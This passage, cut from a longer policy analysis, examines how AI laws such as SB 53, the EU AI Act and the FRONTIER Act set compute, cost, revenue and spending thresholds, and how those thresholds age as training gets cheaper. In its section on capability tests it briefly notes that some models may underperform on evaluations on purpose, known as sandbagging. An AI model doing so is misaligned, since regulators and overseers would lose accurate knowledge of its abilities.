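The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same threshold, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

Hooker objects that no policy justified the threshold it chose. Heim and Koessler offer a rationale much like Wiener's, though it doesn't explain the exact figures. In their account, the American threshold was meant to cover future models with unknown abilities, and the European threshold was meant to cover the leading models of the day. Both thresholds will cover more models as training gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

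The two thresholds also have different legal effects. SB 53's is part of the definition of a frontier model, while the EU's only creates a presumption. The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model qualifies, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

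The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It considers factors such as the model's training data, test results, and number of parameters and users, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold has missed. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a developer may therefore still be covered if it keeps a capable model under 10^25, for instance by distilling it from a larger one.

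The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would come under the EU presumption but not under SB 53. California would need to amend its statute to cover the model if it proved exceptionally dangerous, while in the EU the provider could try to persuade the Commission to exempt it if it proved harmless.

The European approach can correct for models that the threshold wrongly covers or leaves out, but it needs a regulator with enough expertise to judge models individually, and it gives developers less certainty. Under a duty of care, it would be unfair to designate a model after an accident and then hold the developer to statutory duties that didn't apply when it made its decisions. A designation should therefore take effect from a stated date and give the developer time to comply.

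### What counts as training

Even a precise number is ambiguous until the statute says which operations to add up. Imagine a developer with these totals:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 |
| A pretraining run it abandoned | 2 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, so this developer would be below 10^26. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that developers would otherwise have to measure again after every adjustment. The second reason is weaker now because some developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. A law that excluded it would leave out training that contributes much of those models' capability.

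A recital to the EU AI Act includes all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. This would bring in the reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25. (The recital also mentions generating synthetic data, and rules differ on whether to add compute that an earlier developer spent.)

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the compute the developer used on the project, including abandoned runs. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the developer is covered. They worry that companies will otherwise relabel parts of the work to stay below the threshold. But an abandoned run may have contributed nothing to the final model, so counting it makes the total a worse guide to what that model can do. A compromise would be to count an abandoned run only if its weights, data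 or outputs went into the final model, and to require the developer to list the other abandoned runs.

Repeated calculations can matter as much as abandoned runs. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If the whole prediction step is repeated, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations according to the formula would then have used nearly 1.1 × 10^26 operations on the chips. Wording such as "trained using more than 10^26 operations" seems to favour the higher figure, but a sentence in the statute specifying which count applies would settle the question.

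Merged models raise a similar problem. A developer might train two models separately, using 6 × 10^25 operations each, and average their weights. Hooker notes that existing rules don't make clear whether to count one model or both. Counting both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, is the better rule because the merged model draws on both rounds of training and a developer could otherwise split a large project in two to stay under the threshold.

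Casper and colleagues would exempt from the compute total any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skimp on it. Companies might label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

### Capability tests as the trigger

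The main alternative is to cover a model when tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard capability as a better proxy for risk than compute. In theory they would prefer to measure risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for such a rule.

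Under a capability trigger, a developer learns whether it is covered only once it has a model to test, which is too late for duties that should apply before or during training. By then thieves may have copied the weights, or the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. The trigger is also circular, because a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law requires it to test, and one that would rather not know could skip the tests.

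The tests also have weaknesses. Failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Developers can choose tests their model is likely to fail, and some models may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who should choose the benchmarks, and there is no agreed answer.

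Because of these difficulties, Heim and Koessler would use both measures in sequence: compute would determine who must test, and capability would determine what safeguards the model needs. A statute could also require tests at set points during training, which would give some warning before the model was finished. But a model that showed no dangerous ability halfway through could still acquire one in the second half or during reinforcement learning.

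## Setting thresholds on cost, revenue and spending

A regulator cannot tell from a count of operations whether a developer can afford an outside audit. As chips get cheaper, a fixed count also covers smaller companies that the legislature never meant to regulate. American legislators have therefore added tests in dollars. Some measure what it cost to train a particular model, which exempts models that were cheap to train. Others measure the company's revenue, which suggests how easily it could bear the fixed costs of compliance, or its spending on AI, which suggests how close it is to the frontier even if it has no customers yet.

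### What 10^26 operations cost

Critics commonly complained that SB 1047's 10^26 compute threshold would cover far more than frontier models once compute became cheaper, so an amendment added the requirement that training cost more than $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). In the text archived by AGORA, the developer calculates this cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training, and its assessment must be reasonable.

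Using market prices matters because developers pay very different amounts for compute. Some own their data centres, and others get discounts from a cloud company that has invested in them. SB 1047 would have assigned the same cost to two developers that used the same chips for the same time, whatever they actually paid. Because the bill fixed the price at the start of training, a developer could also have worked out in advance whether it would meet the threshold.

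The conversion from operations to dollars is

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where chip speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Assume 40% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million.

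On these assumptions, the cost test excludes no additional models, because any model that passes the compute test has already cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide at a price of about $1.44 an hour. If the price fell to $1, a developer could perform 1.44 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, and the cost test would set the limit.

Engineering choices can have the same effect as a fall in price. At 60% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $93 million, so an efficient developer escapes a law that covers a less efficient developer with an identical model. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the H100's speed, which could reduce the cost to about $70 million. SB 1047 did not distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations.

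The phrase "average market price" also gives the developer some choice in how to calculate cost. It could mean the price of renting a chip for a day or on a three-year contract, and the chip could be an H100 or a newer one. If one reasonable method gives $2 an hour and another gives $1.25, the same training run costs $140 million or $87 million. The attorney general could challenge the developer's choice, but probably only after the model was in use. A statute could avoid this dispute by having an agency publish a reference price every few months.

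### Which spending counts in New York's first version

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), combined the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, but it defined compute cost as only the cost of the "final training run". If a developer had spent $60 million on compute for runs it abandoned and $95 million on the run that produced its model, only the $95 million would have counted, and the bill would not have covered the model.

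Casper and colleagues' argument for counting abandoned runs is stronger for a dollar threshold than for a compute threshold, because a dollar threshold is meant to spare small firms. A company that can write off $60 million of failed training can presumably pay for an audit.

New York's bill also counted a developer as large only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. This added nothing for most developers, because a single model usually had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model. The total could have mattered only for a developer whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones, because the bill set a lower cost threshold of $5 million for those models. Universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research.

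### From cost to revenue

California took a different approach in SB 53. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue test to the bill's compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee listed that increase among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, so the threshold looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of the revenue at which the danger begins.

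California's SB 53, as enacted, defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has since adopted the same test, which replaced one based on compute costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

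A revenue test is easier to apply than a cost test. Companies already keep revenue figures for tax and accounting, and nobody has to estimate the price of a chip-hour. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer knows in January whether it will have the extra duties that year. The drawback is that the duties reach fast-growing companies late. A company that passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, however much it earns in between.

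The test also includes revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would immediately count as a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. This makes sense if the purpose is to find companies that can afford to comply, but grocery sales don't indicate how dangerous the model is.

The California legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that its test could miss some risks. It said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need more legislation. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, but in this act the legislature treated it as a reason to legislate again later.

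### The laboratory with no sales

A revenue test works badly for a laboratory funded by investors instead of customers. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at a reported $32 billion, although it had no product on sale. A similar laboratory could spend $2 billion a year, train a model well above 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research, and a revenue test would miss it.

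This laboratory would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It would not have to publish a safety framework or summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from internal use. It would also not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to someone else. If it did release the model, its report would have to cover only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

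The laboratory would have to report critical safety incidents, but under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied the weights, the laboratory would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The federal FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text on Representative Trahan's website, adds a spending test and divides developers into three groups. To be in any group, a developer must have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

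| Group | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

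The revenue threshold for a large developer averages only about $17 million a year over three years, far below California's $500 million, while the spending threshold averages about $333 million. A laboratory that spends heavily therefore joins the middle group soon after it starts selling anything. The bill also tests each developer on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can qualify before the following January. It has at least 90 days after first qualifying to publish its framework.

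The bill's definition of AI spending includes money for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Otherwise, a company that bought $1.5 billion of chips could spread the expense over five years and show only $300 million a year. It is harder to divide the cost of chips used both to train models and to serve customers. The bill counts amounts "attributable" to development but does not specify how to calculate them.

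Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a developer just below it could in theory delay becoming a large developer by doing less safety testing. The effect is probably small, since testing is a small part of a budget that size. A drafter could remove it by excluding safety spending from the total, as Casper and colleagues recommend for compute.

The bill only partly solves the problem of the laboratory with no revenue. A developer counts as large only if it meets both tests, so a laboratory with no revenue stays in the basic group even if it spends $10 billion. It would have to report more than under SB 53, because the bill counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. But it would not have to publish a framework or have a yearly audit.

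The bill does not define gross revenue, so whether a laboratory is covered might depend on how much interest it earns on its cash. A laboratory holding $2 billion at 4% interest would earn $80 million in a year, enough to pass the $50 million test if interest counts as revenue. A drafter who wants to cover such laboratories should do so directly, by letting high spending qualify a developer even if it has no revenue.

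### Counting affiliates

A company can divide itself into parts that each fall below a threshold. Suppose Alder, the model developer from the nerve-agent story, moves its training work into a subsidiary with no customers. If a revenue threshold applied only to the subsidiary, the subsidiary would stay below it even if Alder earned billions from the model.

SB 53 prevents this by adding the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act also adds affiliates' revenue and spending, but it defines them by control "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, Alder would not be an affiliate if it owned the subsidiary directly. A court might reject that reading because it would make the simplest corporate structure a loophole. Copying SB 53's "directly or indirectly"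 would remove the doubt.

Neither text defines control. A cloud company might own 30% of a laboratory, supply all its chips and appoint one of its directors. If that amounts to control, the cloud company's revenue makes the laboratory a large developer. Otherwise, the laboratory may have almost no revenue to count. A statute could presume control above a set percentage of voting shares and let either side rebut the presumption.

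These definitions count the affiliate's money but give the affiliate no duties. In the example, Alder's revenue makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer, but only the subsidiary has to comply. That may be enough for a disclosure law, but under a duty of care, the subsidiary could be the only defendant after a catastrophe and have no money to pay damages. A drafter could make the controlling company jointly liable, or at least require the developer to hold insurance.

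### Joining tests with "and" and "or"

Adding a test to a statute with "and" narrows the law because a developer must pass every test, while adding one with "or" widens it because passing any one is enough. SB 53 applies its fullest duties to developers that pass both a compute test and a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act requires that a developer pass compute, revenue and spending tests.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer if its models needed more than 10^25 training operations and it either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic develops frontier models and would itself have to comply. The compute threshold is a tenth of the American standard, so smaller companies would be exempt mainly because of the revenue and spending tests. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency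 framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal, which suggested thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill based on its framework. The thresholds the law firm quotes come from the framework, and the private draft may use different ones.

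The table applies the three rules to invented developers. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $8 billion, all from AI | $12 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Laboratory with no sales | None | $2 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
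| Laboratory with a few customers | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Large | Covered |
| Supermarket chain | $40 billion, almost none from AI | $250 million | Large | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Small startup | $80 million | $150 million | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |

Joining the revenue and spending thresholds with "or", as Anthropic does, seems better than joining them with "and" because the rule can then cover a laboratory with no sales. It is also unlikely to burden a struggling startup, since a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research can afford an audit whether the money comes from customers or investors.

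Counting only revenue from AI excludes the supermarket chain, but that revenue can be hard to separate from other revenue. If a search company adds AI summaries to its results and sells more advertising, someone has to decide how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI. Total revenue is a cruder measure but less open to dispute.

Anthropic's framework also has no basic group, so the startup in the table would have no duties under it, even though its model might be as capable as the market leader's. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would at least require the startup to report incidents.

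Reasonable care already adjusts to the risk, so a statute could impose the duty of care itself on every developer that passes the compute test and reserve audits and annual filings for those that also pass a money test. A laboratory with no sales would then owe reasonable care from the start, even if the drafter set the dollar thresholds wrong.

A statute that covers developers who pass "C and R or S" is ambiguous. Anthropic intends C and (R or S), but the phrase could also mean (C and R) or S, which would cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software even if it has never trained a large general-purpose model. Putting the alternatives in a numbered list under the compute requirement avoids the ambiguity.

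### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would go further and apply the law mainly to companies. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute test. Including planned spending avoids the delay in California's revenue test, although a regulator would have to find out what a private company was planning.

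Part of their argument is that model thresholds go out of date too quickly. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

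Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a hostile government steals and uses to build its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might have a highly capable AI agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the agent might use the weaker model's knowledge. A law based on assessing models one at a time could miss all of these dangers.

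Some supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so much of banking law applies to the institution and varies with its size. An AI service that its developer constantly updates and monitors is more like a bank's product than a pill. The comparison with banking is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies of them.

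A company-wide law would also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust a model, combine it with others or connect it to new software. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, which invites disputes about how much change is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it finds in its systems, and separately when it makes an especially risky decision.

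Lawmakers can decide which developers a law covers separately from what it requires of them. A statute can use a compute test to select developers and then regulate security, staffing and internal use of AI across the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a sensible intermediate step. A duty of care could work the same way, requiring reasonable care in everything the developer did that could contribute to a severe harm. SB 1047 instead tied the duty to covered models and their derivatives.

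One objection is that companies would split their research budgets to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar manoeuvres. For instance, labour law can treat several connected companies as one employer, and banking regulators test for common control. An attempt to split a frontier company would also be easy to spot because there are so few of them.

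The other main objection is that, if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law limited to companies spending $1 billion will miss many of the people who can do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear with them first, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A duty of care that also applied to smaller developers would give their victims a stronger claim but would not stop the models from spreading.

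Their sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models whose abilities are comparable to typical human cognition. A company could argue that its research on a specialised coding or biology model has no such aim, and lawyers would then dispute the purpose of the project instead of how much compute it used.

Spending can also fall after a company has built a dangerous model. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion on research in 2027, finishes a powerful model, and cuts its budget to $300 million a year from 2028 onward. Under the sample wording, it would leave the law's scope in January 2029, while thousands of customers might still be using the model. A drafter can close this gap by continuing the duty for any model the company trained while the law covered the company, for as long as the model remains in use.

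## How thresholds age as training gets cheaper

A threshold that fits the industry when a legislature votes on it can fit badly two years later. SB 53's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million stay the same until someone amends them, while developers find better training methods, raise more money, buy cheaper chips and sell more. Some of these changes are reasons to raise a threshold and others are reasons to lower it, so a drafter can't decide which to do just from knowing that AI is getting cheaper.

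The table shows them separately. Its figures for training compute and chips come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its revenue figure comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The range for methods and data is much less certain than the other figures.

| What changes | Recent pace | Effect on a fixed threshold |
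|---|---|---|
| Training methods and data improve | Perhaps 3 to 16 times a year | Capable models slip below a compute threshold |
| The largest training runs grow | 5 times a year | More developers pass a compute threshold |
| Chips get cheaper | 49% more performance per dollar a year | The same training run may no longer reach a cost threshold |
| AI companies sell more | OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year | More developers pass a revenue threshold |

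### Better methods and a fixed compute threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute buys. If it improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C / g^t

operations after t years. Starting from 10^26 operations, the formula gives:

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
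| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

At the slowest of these rates, training a model two years from now to match today's 10^26-operation model would still take slightly more compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25. At six times a year, it would take only about a quarter of that threshold. SB 53 would not cover the new model at any of these rates unless its developer had also trained a larger one.

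Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold one order of magnitude low as a buffer. This tenfold margin lasts about two years if efficiency triples each year, but only ten months if it improves 16-fold each year.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The formula gives a rough estimate of when that could happen. One A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 10^22 operations in a year at full speed, 10,000 times fewer than 10^26. If training efficiency tripled every year, that gap would close in about eight years. It would close in about five years if efficiency grew 6 times a year, and in just over three if it grew 16 times. These estimates assume that efficiency gains found on huge training runs help tiny ones equally, which is doubtful.

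### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3 times a year comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 2024 research for its range of 2 to 6 times a year. Research from that period mostly predates models that reason at length before answering.

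Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to the question with newer models. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k known, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. The yearly efficiency gain is e raised to the power of (the yearly rise in b ÷ k), or e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), which is about 6.

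That result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama families give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, got higher figures from a simpler method in the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a benchmark score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line to those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. The post's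 overall guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

These lines often rest on a handful of models, and one of them implies a gain of about 30,000 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an example of how this happens. Grok 3 was the first model to reach a certain score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with far less compute, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. One commenter called the method unreliable because its results varied so much. But they also expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, and agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

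The two December 2025 estimates also measure slightly different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, to isolate the effect of training compute. MIRI included them to estimate how soon someone could match an existing model by any available means. A drafter usually needs MIRI's estimate, because a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous if its developer used a larger model to build it.

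In February 2026, Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he says the evidence is shoddy. Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of newer models whose developers trained them to do well on those tests, and there is too little public data on training after pretraining to measure its contribution properly. He also accepts a criticism that one of his earlier models might have overstated growth by a factor of up to nine.

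He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Another large part may come from a few inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a study that attributed a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 mainly to such inventions, with only a factor of about 2.6 independent of scale. If that is right, a small laboratory would take longer to match a 10^26 model than the formula implies, because it wouldn't train at the scale where these inventions help most. But the study extrapolated from very small experiments, and good synthetic data might help small laboratories a great deal.

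An average rate also hides large differences between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of that period. Even after allowing for release date and developer, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. The average therefore understates the risk, because a scope clause fails as soon as one unusually efficient developer builds something dangerous below the threshold.

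### Bigger budgets and the number of models covered

Better methods let capable models stay below a compute threshold, but bigger budgets lead more models to exceed it. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, a threshold equal to the largest run when it was set would be a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in investment, chips and model releases. It forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first such model in its data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The paper also considers a pessimistic scenario, in which investment soon levels off, and an optimistic one, in which investors spend heavily and many more companies compete.

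| Models above 10^26 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, whose median for the end of 2028 was 81, gave a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

Epoch counted models, and one developer may release several in a year, so a regulator should not read these figures as the number of companies to supervise. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a fifth frontier model must publish another transparency report, but the number of regulated developers stays the same. However, Epoch included only notable, publicly known models and treated all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model. The count would be higher under a law that treated each substantially modified version as a separate model.

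The forecasts are hard to check against what happened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch's median scenario assumed 18% growth a year. This suggests a slower start than forecast, although Epoch had warned that counts for recent years tend to be low until reporting catches up. The index also found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers an outsider needs to estimate training compute.

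When developers don't publish a model's training compute, researchers have to guess it. For its list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI looked for models that scored as well as ones known to have passed that threshold, then estimated their compute. This method gets less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a good score no longer implies a large training run. A duty to notify the regulator, like the EU's, would give a better count.

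Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. *The Closing Window* instead recommends lowering a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The two recommendations suit different aims. A threshold meant to catch unfamiliar abilities should rise with the frontier, while one meant to prevent a particular harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, should fall as models capable of it get cheaper to train, because those models remain dangerous after better ones come out.

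The second aim is more natural for a duty of reasonable care against specified harms. Covering extra models also costs less under such a duty than under an audit law. But lowering the threshold far enough would bring in most of the industry, and the formula doesn't specify where to stop.

### Cost and revenue thresholds

At the prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the amount of computation a dollar can rent grew by 49% a year, in line with Epoch's figure for chip purchases, the same run would cost about $94 million a year later and no longer meet SB 1047's joint test of compute and cost. After three years, a model would need about 2.4 × 10^26 operations to meet it.

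Real prices would fall less smoothly. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A cost test could therefore stay accurate for a year or more and then suddenly become too narrow.

The bigger problem is that the savings from cheaper chips and better methods multiply. Suppose training efficiency improves threefold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year. A capability that cost $100 million when the law passed would cost about $5 million two years later. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would cost about $1.3 million. The leading developers would still easily meet the threshold, since their training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. But the threshold would no longer cover the developers just behind them, who could reproduce last year's frontier capabilities on a modest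 budget.

Revenue thresholds, by contrast, cover more companies over time, because they stay fixed while sales grow. OpenAI's annualised revenue went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 (You and Bye). Both passed California's $500 million threshold long ago, so the effect matters mainly for smaller companies. A company with $50 million in sales that tripled every year would pass $500 million in just over two years. This is fairly harmless under SB 53, since the company must also have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and by then it could probably afford to comply.

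### Reinforcement learning and compute at use

A developer's best model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. In Epoch's newsletter, Ho adds that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, but used around a fifth as much training compute.

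A model threshold can produce odd results when a stronger model takes less compute to train. Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a stronger successor with 8 × 10^25. SB 53 still covers the developer because of the first model, but the second isn't a frontier model and needs no transparency report.

Reinforcement learning explains part of the change. Ho cites an estimate that it raised early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. On Epoch's index of general capability, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

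MIRI assumed in its post that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in its data, with Grok 4 as a named exception. As post-training's share grows, whether a law counts reinforcement learning compute matters more, but even a law that counts it leaves out the compute used to run the model.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B only seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. In its reasoning mode, the newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, however, the newer model costs more to run because it produces many more tokens for each answer. Some of the compute that the developer saved in training has therefore shifted to the user.

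The post argues that this hardly matters for catastrophic risk, since a serious criminal can easily afford to run a model. It cites research in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The commenter who had doubted the method replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks a model can do. Both points seem right, but drafters can rely less on the second each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

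### How soon open-weight models catch up

Efficiency gains help only people who train models. Everyone else can wait for a developer to publish the weights of a good enough model, and the wait has become short. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index.

The lag is similar or a little longer for hacking skills. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, from The Decoder, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch AI measured six to seven months, using a model from China's Z.ai. The true lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Even if the lag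 is closer to a year, it is shorter than a legislature usually takes to amend a statute.

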